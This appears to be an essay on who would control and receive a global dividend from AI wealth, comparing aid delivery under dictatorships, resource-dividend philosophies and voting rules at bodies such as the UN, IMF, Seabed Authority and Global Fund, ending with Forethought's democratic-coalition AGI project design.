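Some people hope to avoid banks. Gilbert, in *Global Universal Basic Income*, a post for Equal Right, suggests sending money over a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions that no single authority controls. Recipients would still need internet access and someone willing to exchange their digital money for food. Gilbert considers the public record an advantage because anyone could check that the fund was paying fairly. But the police could also use it to find recipients if they could work out who owned each digital wallet. BYSOL, another fund that helps Belarusians, keeps its payment methods secret for this reason. That is sensible for a small charity, but a fund could not keep monthly payments to 30 million Karvians secret.

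The third requirement is local currency, and here a government can take a large part of the money without touching anyone's account. Under Bashar al-Assad, Syria made aid agencies buy Syrian pounds at an official rate. In March 2021 a dollar was worth 4,700 pounds on the open market, but agencies got 1,500. The part of each dollar lost is

1 − (official rate / market rate) = 1 − 1,500 / 4,700 = 0.68

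A $50 dividend at that rate would buy about $16 worth of goods. *How the Assad Regime Systematically Diverts Tens of Millions in Aid*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, used 779 United Nations purchasing records to estimate that UN agencies converted at least $113 million in 2020 and lost $60 million of it. The true figure was higher, because the records left out salaries, cash assistance and the work of other charities. A UN official later acknowledged that exchange rates had affected some programmes, according to the Associated Press' *Foreign aid lost in Syria exchange rate distortions* (2021).

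The rate had improved by then, reportedly because the UN had bargained for a better one, and the loss had fallen to 32%. Paying in dollars would avoid the exchange. Lebanon allowed aid agencies to do this, but Assad's government treated people who traded in dollars almost as traitors.

Lastly, an organisation with staff in a country needs permission to work there. Uganda's cabinet had approved GiveDirectly's programme to pay 120,000 people in six cities about $27 a month for three months. The charity had enrolled more than 47,000 of them by September 2020, when the interior ministry's regulator of nongovernmental organisations suspended it. The regulator had asked about the charity's registration and funding, and whether cash would make people lazy. The US embassy said the charity had answered the questions and that nobody had found irregularities. But the United States could no longer meet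 the terms of its contract and withdrew nearly $10 million, according to Jerving (2020), in *In Uganda, a government suspension results in a $10M loss for GiveDirectly*. Another 18,000 people in the charity's other programmes stopped receiving money. GiveDirectly later prepared to resume work, as Development Diaries' *Uganda* reported. In January 2026 the same regulator suspended seven human rights groups at once, according to FIDH's *Suspension of at least seven human rights NGOs ahead of general elections*.

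The general may not need to do any of this if he can tax the dividend. UNHCR tells applicants in Belarus that its cash assistance is taxable if they have stayed in the country for more than 183 days in a year, unless the authorities have registered it as humanitarian aid. Bannister and Garcia would let governments tax back some or all of the dividends to fund public services. They hope voters would agree, but their plan has no way to distinguish a parliament that wants to build clinics from a general who wants to buy tanks. The general could also cut food subsidies by as much as the dividend brought in.

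These cases may make a world dividend look harder than it would be. Guaidó and BY_help were paying on behalf of each government's opponents, so the authorities treated the money as an attack. A fund that paid every Karvian, including the general's soldiers, would be much less threatening. The general might welcome $1.5 billion a year in foreign money, keep a share through the exchange rate and claim the credit, so he seems more likely to make a deal on his own terms than to ban the payments.

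### Who may collect for a people

The philosopher Thomas Pogge defends a Global Resources Dividend in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002). It would require governments to share a small part of the value of any natural resources they use or sell. He suggested raising about 1% of world income, then roughly $300 billion a year. At today's output, the same share would be about $1.2 trillion, or $1,500 for each of the poorest 800 million people.

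Pogge compares the poor to owners of preferred stock, which pays an income but usually carries no vote. The poor could not tell Saudi Arabia whether to pump its oil, but they would have a right to part of the proceeds. This is benefit-sharing without power-sharing. He would spend the money on ending poverty rather than pay everyone an equal sum.

Pogge expects the objection that corrupt rulers would steal the money. He would normally pay governments, but only those that used the money well, which would give the others a reason to improve. He accepts that some rulers prefer their people poor and easy to control. In those countries he would pay the poor directly, or fund their organisations, UN agencies or charities. If none of these worked, he would spend the money in other countries, where it could do more good.

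This rule makes sense if the aim is to reduce poverty as much as possible. But the incentive would have little effect on the general, because he makes more from ruling Karvia than a well-run poverty programme would let him keep. Paying the poor directly also requires identification, accounts, currency and permission.

Part of Pogge's argument carries over to AI. One of his reasons for the dividend is that rich people use up most of the world's resources and shut the poor out without compensating them. That applies well to the electricity, water and minerals that data centres consume, but less well to the knowledge that models are trained on, because an encyclopaedia is still there after a company has trained on it, while a barrel of oil is gone once burned. His other reasons are that rich countries impose unfair economic rules on the poor, and that today's inequality grew out of conquest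 and slavery. Neither depends on the wealth coming from natural resources, so they support sharing any large fortune and give AI wealth no special status. A tax on chips would be close to the charge Pogge had in mind, because it would fall on physical goods that a few companies make.

Leif Wenar, another philosopher, is more concerned with who may sell a country's resources. If a gang seizes a petrol station, it does not become the lawful owner of the petrol. Yet if a gang seizes a country, foreign companies can buy the oil from it, and courts abroad will treat those companies as the owners. Wenar argues in *Blood Oil* (2016) that this is trade in stolen goods. Under the two main human rights treaties of 1966, peoples may freely dispose of their natural wealth, so he concludes that a country's oil belongs to its people, and that rulers may sell it only if citizens can find out about the sales,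 discuss them and object without risking severe punishment.

He therefore asks importing countries to stop buying from rulers who fail this test, which is much less demanding than full democracy. If another country kept buying from them, the importers would charge duties on its goods and put the money in trust for the people whose oil it had bought. The trust would pay out once they had a government that passed the test.

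The first part of Wenar's argument does not carry over to AI, because it starts from something people already own. No treaty gives Karvians a share in an American AI company, so they would need a separate argument for one, such as the argument from shared knowledge. But once a fund has declared that every person owns part of it, the rest of Wenar's argument applies. The general has no more right to collect Karvians' dividends than to sell their oil. AI wealth is also easier to keep from him, because shares held in another country are beyond his soldiers' reach, unlike an oil field.

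In Wenar's view, a country's people own its oil together, so a free Karvia could decide to spend the proceeds on schools. The Windfall Trust would instead give each person a separate claim, so a future Karvian parliament could fairly complain that foreigners had decided for its citizens that they should have cheques.

Pogge and Wenar also disagree about what to do when no payment can get through safely. Pogge would spend the farmer's share on poor people in other countries, while Wenar's approach would save it for her. If the fund set aside $1.5 billion a year for Karvians at a 4% return, after ten years it would hold about $18 billion, or $600 for each of them. Saving the money respects her ownership, but she might die before receiving any. A balance that large would also give the next ruler a strong reason to stage an election convincing enough to release it.

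### Who decides how much and when

Neither the Windfall Trust nor Equal Right has settled who would decide how much of the income to pay out and how much to invest, which is a choice between people alive now and people not yet born. The economist Guy Standing, who has long campaigned for a basic income, would limit that choice by rule. In *Building a Commons Capital Fund*, he argues that those who manage common property have a duty to pass on as much value as they inherited. He wants independent gatekeepers to enforce this duty, though someone would still have to appoint them.

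The order of payment is just as open to dispute. If the fund pays the poorest people first, it needs to know how poor people are in each country, and most of that information comes from surveys that governments run or permit. The general would have an incentive to make Karvia look poorer than it is. The fund would also need a rule for when theft is bad enough to stop payments, and a person or committee to apply that rule to the general.

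Bannister and Garcia discuss two ways to govern their climate fund. One is to put it under the United Nations, after reforms to make the UN more democratic. Governments would then have a large say. The other is a citizens' assembly chosen by lot, like the one Global Assembly ran in 2021. Global Assembly picked 100 places at random from population data, and local organisations there put forward 675 people. A lottery then chose 100 of them to match the world's population by sex, age, region, education and attitude to climate change. They spent 68 hours online discussing what to do about the climate.

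An assembly like that has no seats for governments, so the general would not get a vote. It would also give Karvians little say. A random draw of 100 people from 8 billion would include someone from a country of 30 million about one time in three. If a Karvian were chosen, a local organisation that the general tolerates would have nominated her, and she would have to go home afterwards.

Alaskans who disliked the cut in their dividend could vote against the governor who made it. Recipients of a world dividend would have no such vote unless the fund gave them one. The general could offer to let the payments through in return for a seat on the board. If the founders agreed, they would share power with him after all. If they refused, the farmer might lose her $50 without having had a vote on that decision either.

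## How existing international bodies allocate votes

If the founders gave the general a seat on the board in return for letting payments through, how much power they gave up would depend on how the board counted votes. International organisations already use several voting rules, and most of these organisations have dictatorships as members. Depending on the rule, non-democratic states could hold 31% of the votes over AI wealth or 74%.

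### One country, one vote

Each of the 193 members of the United Nations General Assembly has one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Most decisions need a simple majority of the members voting, while the budget and other important questions need two-thirds. A member does not have to be a democracy to vote, but it loses its vote if it falls two full years behind on its contributions.

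The Assembly does choose who speaks for a country when two groups claim to be its government. After the army seized power in Myanmar and the Taliban took over Afghanistan in 2021, the Assembly left both seats with envoys of the fallen governments. If other states treated Karvia this way, an ambassador from before the coup could keep voting for a country her government no longer controlled. Most rulers who take power by force eventually get the seat, because other governments have to deal with whoever is in charge.

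In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted to appoint a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which the United States opposed as an overreach. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records that the United States asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. The majority therefore included both democracies and dictatorships. The result had little effect on the two countries that lost, because the panel can only publish reports.

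Small and poor states have gained most from the one-country, one-vote rule. It lets them set the agenda and bargain with their votes, but it has given them much less control over money. The General Assembly approves the UN's regular budget of a few billion dollars a year and divides the bill mainly by national income. In 1985 the US was paying a quarter of the bill, and Congress voted to cut that share to a fifth unless votes on the budget were weighted by contribution. The Assembly kept one country, one vote, but agreed the next year to settle the budget by consensus wherever possible, which gives the largest payers something close to a veto. Donors also give UN agencies much larger sums voluntarily and often specify what the money is for. No international body has ever allocated close to $400 billion a year by giving each country one vote.

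### Votes for money

At the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, votes follow money. Each member pays in a *quota* that depends mainly on the size of its economy. Merling (2023) gives the rule as one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs, the IMF's own unit of account) of quota, plus some basic votes, which are the same for every country:

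votes = basic votes + quota / 100,000

Each member of the International Monetary Fund has about 1,450 basic votes, plus votes based on its quota. The United States has a quota of 83 billion SDRs and about 831,000 votes, or 16.5% of the total. Armenia's quota of 129 million SDRs gives it fewer than 1,300 votes, so basic votes make up more than half of its votes.

Ordinary IMF decisions, including loans, need a simple majority of the votes cast, though the directors usually settle them by consensus. The biggest decisions, such as changing the quotas, need 85%. Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision-making and governance* (2020) points out that this gives the United States, the only member with more than 15%, an effective veto. The World Bank works similarly. According to World Bank's *United States* (2026), the United States held 16.05% of the votes in the Bank's main lending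 arm in April. World Bank's *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries* gives Australia 39,911 votes and Afghanistan 1,363, although Afghanistan has more people.

The rule has benefited the countries that were rich when governments last agreed on the shares. The IMF's *Appendix IV. Executive Directors and voting power* (2017) lists Japan with 6.16% of the votes and China with 6.09%. Those shares have hardly changed since, although China's economy is now about four and a half times as large as Japan's. *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions* (Nordquist and Christoph, 2024) names American and Japanese reluctance to increase China's role as an obstacle to reform, and describes the review due in 2028 as the first real chance since 2010 to change the shares.

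Non-democratic members have not been able to outvote the others at the IMF, but they have received a lot of money through it. In August 2021 the IMF created $650 billion of Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), which are reserves that a government can exchange for dollars, paying interest on what it uses. The IMF distributed them to every member in proportion to its quota, so non-democratic members did not have to win a vote to get their share. Low-income countries received about $21 billion in total, and the United States more than $110 billion. Countries that researchers now class as autocracies hold about 30% of quotas, so their share was about $190 billion.

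The IMF kept Venezuela and Afghanistan from using their new reserves because its members did not agree on who governed those countries. In 2026 it resumed relations with Venezuela after a seven-year pause, once members holding a majority of the votes had established relations with the Venezuelan government. Weighted votes can therefore decide who represents a country as well as how much that representative's vote counts. Under this rule, the general's chance of a seat would depend mostly on the governments of the United States, Japan and Europe.

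The satellite organisation Intelsat tied each member's votes to its investment. An AI fund that did the same would give the United States most of the votes, since most AI wealth is there.

### Counting the non-democratic states

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the classification of V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem draws on more than 4,200 country experts. A country counts as a democracy if it has free and fair multiparty elections and reasonable freedom of speech and association. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that fall short of this standard, and a closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for its chief executive. At the end of 2025 there were 92 autocracies and 87 democracies.

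Some of the places V-Dem rates, such as Taiwan, Hong Kong and Zanzibar, are not UN members. Of the 193 UN members, V-Dem rates 87 as autocracies and 85 as democracies. It does not rate the other 21, which all have fewer than half a million people.

The table applies this list to four rules. The population total comes from V-Dem, GDP from IMF estimates for 2025 at market exchange rates, and the last row is calculated from members' quotas.

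| Rule | All non-democratic states | China | India | Other non-democratic states | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country, one vote | 45% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 44% | 0.5% |
| Votes by population | 74% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Votes by GDP | 35% | 16.6% | 3.5% | 15% | 26.1% |
| IMF votes | 31% | 6.1% | 2.6% | 22% | 16.5% |

The totals differ so much mainly because of China and India, which have more than a third of the world's people but only two of the 193 votes in the General Assembly. The other non-democratic states are numerous and mostly poor, so they hold a larger share of votes when each country has one vote than when votes depend on money. Replacing IMF votes with one country, one vote would raise the non-democratic share from 31% to 45%. Weighting votes by population would raise it to 74%, and nearly half of that would belong to China and India.

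Even the GDP row depends on how GDP is converted between currencies. Market exchange rates make poorer countries' economies look small, because things like haircuts and rent cost less there. Adjusting for local prices raises the non-democratic share from 35% to about half.

How much power a share of votes gives depends on the majority required. Non-democratic states have 45% of the votes in the General Assembly, so they could not pass anything on their own, but they could block any decision that needed two-thirds. At the IMF they have 31%, which is too little to approve a loan on their own. China, India, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Mexico together have 15.1% of IMF votes, just enough to block a change in the quotas. A fund that needed large majorities to act would therefore let several different groups of countries, democratic and non-democratic, block its decisions.

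The non-democratic states are not one bloc, although these sums treat them as one. V-Dem classes both Russia and Ukraine as electoral autocracies, but when the General Assembly appointed the AI panel, Ukraine abstained and its representative objected to the expert Russia nominated.

India's classification affects the result most, and other researchers classify it differently. The Economist Intelligence Unit, for example, has called it a flawed democracy. Counting India as a democracy would cut the non-democratic share from 74% to 56% by population and from 35% to 31% by GDP, but would barely change the share by number of countries. V-Dem also marks some countries, including Mexico, Indonesia, Nigeria and Kenya, as too close to the line to classify with confidence. Depending on how these are classified, between 80 and 100 UN members are autocracies, or 41% to 52% of the Assembly.

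The United States is still classed as a democracy, but Nord and colleagues report that in 2025 it lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years, and they count it among 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic. If it were reclassified as non-democratic, the non-democratic share would rise to 61% by GDP and 47% of IMF votes. A fund that barred non-democratic governments would then have to exclude the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power.

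A list that divides countries into two groups hides large differences. It puts Singapore with North Korea, and a government that steals aid with one that builds good clinics. The list also goes out of date. Bangladesh, with about 2% of the world's people, was classified as a closed autocracy at the end of 2025 but held a general election in February.

### What a vote can buy

Much of a vote's value comes from what other governments will pay for it. In a 2006 paper, the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that American aid to a country rose by 59% and UN aid by 8% while it held one of the ten two-year seats on the UN Security Council. The increase was larger in years of major diplomatic events, when votes were worth more, and it began and ended with the term, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

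A seat on a lender's board also seems to bring a country more money. Kaja and Werker found in 2010 that developing countries with a director on the World Bank's board received about twice as much from its main lending arm as those without one. They thought boardroom relationships were a more likely cause than votes. Giving the general a seat with a tiny vote might therefore do more harm than it seems to, because he would spend years in meetings with the people who approve payments.

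The same kind of trade happens in the General Assembly. Axel Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele concluded in 2008 that American grants and budget support had bought votes there. Dreher and other colleagues later found that African governments that voted with China more often received more Chinese aid. A fund that paid people everywhere under a fixed formula could make this trade harder, since a government whose citizens had a secure income from abroad would have less need to sell its vote. But if the fund's board could change the payments, governments would have one more thing to trade.

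In 2010, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith found that the economies of countries elected to the Security Council shrank by 3.5% compared with those of similar countries that were not elected, over the two years of membership and the two years after it. Their press also became less free. The damage was greatest in non-democratic countries. Countries are not elected at random, so other differences may explain part of this, but the findings fit the idea that rulers use the extra money to stay in power. A seat on the fund's board could therefore make Karvians worse off even if the general never touched their dividends.

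Some evidence on theft comes from Jørgen Juel Andersen, Niels Johannesen and Bob Rijkers, who compared World Bank payments to 22 very aid-dependent countries with those countries' bank deposits in offshore havens. In the quarters when aid was paid, deposits rose by about 7.5% of the aid. That is far below the 60% the general took in the earlier example, but it leaves out money officials spent at home or put into property.

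### Chambers for the seabed

The nearest legal precedent for a fund that owes something to everyone is the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which declares the minerals of the deep seabed, beyond any country's jurisdiction, to be "the common heritage of mankind". Anyone who mines them under the convention must pay the International Seabed Authority, which must share the proceeds fairly, with particular regard for developing countries. The treaty turns a claim much like Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's into law.

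All of the Authority's members, about 170 of them, have one vote each in its Assembly. A 36-member Council takes most of the important decisions, and its members come from five groups:

- four of the largest consumers or importers of the minerals;
- four of the largest investors in seabed mining;
- four major exporters of the same minerals from mines on land;
- six developing countries with special interests, such as islands and landlocked states;
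- eighteen countries chosen to give a fair geographical spread.

In the Council of the International Seabed Authority, the consumers, investors and exporters each form a chamber, and the developing countries in the Council's other two groups form a fourth. A decision on a matter of substance needs a two-thirds majority overall and no majority against it in any chamber. Three of the four large consumers can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support. Governments added this system in 1994, largely to win over the United States and other industrial countries, which feared that poorer states would outvote them. They also reserved a place for the United States among the consumers.

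The chambers of the International Seabed Authority's Council protect economic interests, regardless of a member's form of government. China and Russia have held seats as large consumers, and a dictatorship with big copper mines could qualify as an exporter. Non-democratic members have not directed any mining revenue, because the Authority has not yet approved any commercial mining and so has none to share.

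### Why the seabed has no sharing formula

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires the benefits of deep-seabed mining to be shared fairly but does not set anyone's share. The International Seabed Authority (2021) reported that its Finance Committee had compared three formulas for dividing royalties, using standard measures of inequality and welfare. The committee also had an online model that showed how much each member would receive under each formula.

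An invented formula shows what the members would be arguing about. Suppose each country's share is proportional to

population × (1 / income per person)^*e*

where *e* sets how strongly the formula favours poor countries. Compare Karvia, with 30 million people and an income of $1,000 each, with a country of the same size and an income of $10,000 each. If *e* is 0, they receive the same amount. If *e* is 0.5, Karvia gets 76% of what the two receive together, and if *e* is 1 it gets 91%. Economics can't settle the right value of *e*, because it expresses how much more a dollar should count for a poor person. Each government can work out which value suits it best, and the convention requires the Council to agree on sharing rules by consensus, so a single objector can hold up the whole formula. Unless *e* is 0, the general would gain by reporting a low income.

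The small sums at stake have also removed any urgency. *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing* reports that the Finance Committee released its first draft framework only in 2024, about half a century after the idea entered negotiations. Early mining would bring in little, and that money would first cover the Authority's running costs and compensate developing countries whose own mines lost business. In *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, a study for Greenpeace, which opposes seabed mining, Bombaka and Tippet (2026) find it uncertain whether the Finance Committee's proposals would meet the convention's standard of real benefits for developing countries.

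The Authority has therefore turned towards a Common Heritage Fund, which would pool the money instead of dividing it among governments. Members would then have to agree on which projects to pay for and who picks them, rather than on each country's share. At the July 2026 session, Jamaica, Costa Rica, Brazil and Argentina insisted that work on the fund should not rule out other ways of distributing the money, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026). A draft decision from the same month (International Seabed Authority, 2026) asks the committee to keep working on the fund. The mining rules are also unfinished. JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026) reports that the Council's March session left benefit-sharing, liability and environmental compensation unresolved.

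The seabed negotiations are discouraging for the idea behind the Windfall Clause, that people will agree to share more easily before anyone knows who will be rich. Governments agreed early that the seabed belongs to everyone, but then spent decades failing to agree on amounts, partly because there was no money to make a decision urgent. Members of an AI fund would do better to write its formula into the founding agreement, while they still have something to lose by walking away.

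The United States never joined the convention, despite its reserved seat. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining under American law. A few days later The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary for a US permit to mine in international waters instead of waiting for the Authority. It quickly found investors, including a South Korean metals company that put in $85.2 million in June. A miner with only an American permit would owe the Authority nothing, though the United States could choose to pass something on. Trump's order asked officials to report on whether a separate way of sharing the benefits would be feasible.

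One rich country outside a treaty can offer companies a way around it, even after negotiators have rewritten the voting rules to suit that country. The Seabed Authority at least manages minerals that most states accept belong to everyone. An AI fund would start with nothing, and most of the wealth to be shared would be in the United States. The fund would have to persuade American companies to contribute or Congress to tax them, because its members' votes would bind neither.

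### Two blocs at the Global Fund

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, far more than the Seabed Authority, and it gives votes to people outside government. Its board has 20 voting members, ten from donors and ten from implementers, the countries and communities where its programmes run. Eight others, including representatives of the World Health Organization and the World Bank, attend without a vote.

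*The Global Fund Board*, by the Developing Country NGO Delegation, lists the holders of the implementers' ten votes. Seven belong to regional groups of governments, two to nongovernmental organisations from richer and poorer countries, and one to communities affected by the diseases the fund targets. Private foundations and companies have seats in the donors' bloc. The board needs a two-thirds majority in both blocs to appoint an executive director. If all ten implementers vote, that means seven in favour, so the seven government groups could approve a candidate for their bloc without the other three members. Those three could block a candidate only by winning over at least one government group.

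On the Global Fund's board, neither donors nor recipients can appoint someone the other side strongly opposes, however much money they give or receive. This protects donors' money, and patients' groups have a vote that neither the General Assembly nor the IMF offers them. Africa has a smaller share of the votes than of the funding. The African Constituency Bureau's *Africa's Voice at the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting* reports that more than three-quarters of the fund's resources go to the continent, but Africa's two regional groups have two of the 20 votes.

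The general would have little direct power on such a board, because Karvia would share a vote with its neighbours, some of them democracies, and he could influence the group's position only by persuading them. He would have more influence at home. In each country a committee that includes officials, charities and patients draws up the request for money, and an independent panel of experts reviews it. The fund ties later payments to results and has an inspector general who investigates theft. It can pay a charity or a UN agency instead of a ministry.

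These safeguards can protect the money but may not get it to people. In 2005 the Global Fund cancelled grants worth about $98 million in Myanmar because the military government restricted the movement of staff delivering and checking the programmes. Patients lost the treatment those grants would have paid for, though other donors later set up a fund to pay for some of it.

The fund also depends on donors, who can give less whenever they like. Its country grants for 2026 to 2028 total $10.78 billion, the lowest allocation since the 2020 funding cycle, according to Devex's *Global Fund fundraising shortfall hits country allocations*. Recipients have half the votes on the board, but they can't use them to make a donor pay. A fund that owned AI shares would have its own income, so its recipients' votes would count for more than they do here.

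### The UN's fund for AI capacity

The Global Fund is the main model for a much smaller fund that the UN has proposed for AI. In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", and member states asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for ways to finance one. His response, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025), suggests starting with $1 billion to $3 billion. The money would pay for computing power, data, training and national strategies in countries with little or no AI capacity over two to four years.

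Contributions would be voluntary. Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the money, and large technology companies might donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. A company that handled $1 trillion of those transactions a year would give $100 million to $500 million.

A steering committee of donors, UN agencies, representatives of recipient countries and other interested parties would guide the fund. Independent experts would assess proposals, and an advisory group would collect the views of smaller donors and civil society. The UN would publish all contributions and decisions. The report also suggests adapting the Global Fund's board with "balanced representation". It does not specify the number of seats, who would fill them or how large a majority decisions would need, and those details would determine who controlled the fund.

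The report does not require recipients to have a particular form of government, and many of the countries with the least AI capacity are non-democratic. Its principles include national ownership, so projects would follow each government's own plans. The general could influence how the money was spent in Karvia without a vote on the committee. He might ask for a data centre and a training programme for officials, and his police could use both. The report repeatedly mentions human rights, and the fund could refuse a project on those grounds, but only if its experts checked who would use the equipment.

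Even $3 billion would come to a one-time sum of less than 40 cents per person worldwide. The fund would build the capacity to use AI, not share profits from it, so it is benefit-sharing through access. Still, it is the only AI scheme discussed so far that the UN's member states have formally requested.

The fund is also still only a proposal. Guterres called for $3 billion at a summit in New Delhi in February, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits* (2026). In July all 193 UN members met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank building AI capacity first, while most others put safety first. In its *Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026),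 the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked the meeting to set up the fund.

China is building its own organisation. Tanner and colleagues report that in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, with a planned headquarters in Shanghai. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres still described the UN fund as something he had proposed, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, and the second Global Dialogue will meet in New York in May.

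## A voting coalition of democracies

Dictatorships vote in almost every body that shares money across borders. In January 2026 Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published two notes proposing instead that a few democracies would control an international project to build AGI, and countries outside it would receive part of the profits but little or no power. *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives the reasons, and *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adds a design and a draft treaty.

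Forethought holds these views weakly. Most of the work in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which includes both notes, comes from a line of research it does not plan to continue. Forethought argues only that a coalition of democracies becomes more attractive if the first AGI project might turn into a world government, and leaves open whether such a coalition is best overall. It expects many of the design's details to be wrong. It has also grown more hesitant about an international project, because it now puts more weight on the possibility that AI will improve itself less dramatically and that commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems safe. The design is still useful because few proposals of this size specify who would hold how many votes.

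### A board that could govern the world

Whoever builds an AGI has to decide what rules it follows, and in an international project the board would settle the cases that the rules left unclear. If the AGI improved very quickly, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. Its board would then in effect be a world government. Forethought calls this speculative and thinks it depends on how fast AI progresses, for how long, and how concentrated that progress is. If competitors kept up, the board would run a very profitable project, and its votes would mainly be about money.

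Forethought wants governments to lead the AGI project because a privately built AGI might obey a chief executive or a few shareholders. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would instead leave development to companies with shareholders around the world. Forethought also prefers a coalition of democracies to a project under the United Nations. It accepts that a UN project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but thinks it would be less feasible, more likely to make concessions to authoritarian governments and more likely to stall in the Security Council.

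Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* uses a calculation to argue for including several governments. Suppose the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat. That is the risk if one leader controls the project alone. If four such leaders would all have to cooperate, the risk falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes that the four are independent, but democracies can decline together, as V-Dem's recent data suggest. It also assumes that the voting rule requires all four to agree.

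### Nine founders and a satellite company

The model for the project is Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that the United States held 60.1% of the votes, while important decisions needed a larger majority. To secure these favourable terms quickly, the United States promised to renegotiate later. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the globe by 1969. Members began negotiating a permanent agreement that year, and it took effect in 1973. Each member's votes then depended on how much it used the satellites, so the American share could shrink as other countries' use grew.

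Intelsat was never limited to democracies. UK Parliament's *Special Agreement concluded pursuant to Article II* (1964) lists Algeria, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and Iraq among the members. The Supreme Court E-Library's *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964), a Philippine copy of the founding text, opens with the principle that satellite communications should be available to all nations without discrimination.

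Forethought would start "Intelsat for AGI" with nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan also makes such chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group so that China is more likely to join. Members would pay for the project and agree not to train models above a certain size without its approval. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AGI.

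| Holder | Share of equity | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Governments, companies and individuals that buy in later | 23% | Only if a government owns it |

A country is in good standing if it has not trained a very large model without permission or attacked a member, including by hacking. Half of the reserved 10% would be split equally among countries and the other half in proportion to population.

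### Who can reach two-thirds

Under the draft treaty, votes are proportional to equity, but companies and individuals have no votes. The treaty does not settle whether the reserved 10% of equity carries votes. The rule that votes follow equity suggests that it does, but the treaty also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and many of the countries that hold these shares would not be members.

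Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions need two-thirds. These include which company to hire, what limits to put on the AI's rules, when to deploy a model, whether a country is in good standing and how to amend the treaty. Forethought says the United States would have 52% of the votes, too few to make a major decision alone. The 52% figure is correct only if every share votes, or if non-voting shares still count towards the total. If the project counts only voting shares, the American percentage depends on who buys the 23%.

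| Who owns the 23% | Does the reserved 10% vote? | US share of votes | All nine founders | Could the US make a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Yes | 52% | 67% | No |
| Governments | No | 58% | 74% | No |
| Companies, or nobody yet | Yes | 68% | 87% | Yes |
| Companies, or nobody yet | No | 78% | 100% | Yes |

Other governments would have to buy a little over 1% of the equity to bring the United States below two-thirds of the votes if the reserved shares vote, and more than 11% if they do not. The project would sell its shares in stages, so the United States could be strongest at the start, when the members choose the company and write the AI's first rules.

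If shares without votes counted toward the total, a major decision would need 66.7% of all the equity, and the nine founders own 67%. Until other governments bought in, almost any founder could block a major decision. The draft doesn't specify whether to count these shares, so the same treaty could give the United States complete control or give a veto to a country as small as the Netherlands.

Forethought's description of the design has a second safeguard: at least two-thirds of the founders must also agree to a major decision. The United States would then need the support of five of the other eight founders, and any four of them could block it. An autocratic takeover by vote would need six ambitious leaders. If each has a 20% chance of being ambitious, the chance of that is about 1 in 16,000. The draft treaty omits this safeguard, though it would be easy to add. Without it, the chance could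 be as high as 20%, the figure for a single leader.

None of this limits the United States on ordinary decisions, where 52% is enough. The list of major decisions does not include how much profit to pay out each year, although the list may not be complete. If the payout is an ordinary decision, the United States could reinvest all the profits in larger models, and the reserved 10% would pay nothing that year. The Windfall Clause has the same weakness.

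The nine founders have 67% of the votes. Even if other governments bought every share on sale and the reserved shares voted, together they would have 33%, just short of what they need to block the founders. One reader complained to Forethought that the scheme would be a permanent world dictatorship by the five English-speaking founders. The reader is right that the rest of the world couldn't block the founders, but wrongly attributed the whole 67% to those five, and Forethought intends the arrangement to be temporary.

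### What China could buy

The project would start as a coalition of democracies, but any government could join later by buying equity and accepting the rules. The draft treaty names China among the governments it invites. Forethought does not propose China as a founder because it presumes the United States would refuse. Keeping China out altogether would take a two-thirds vote.

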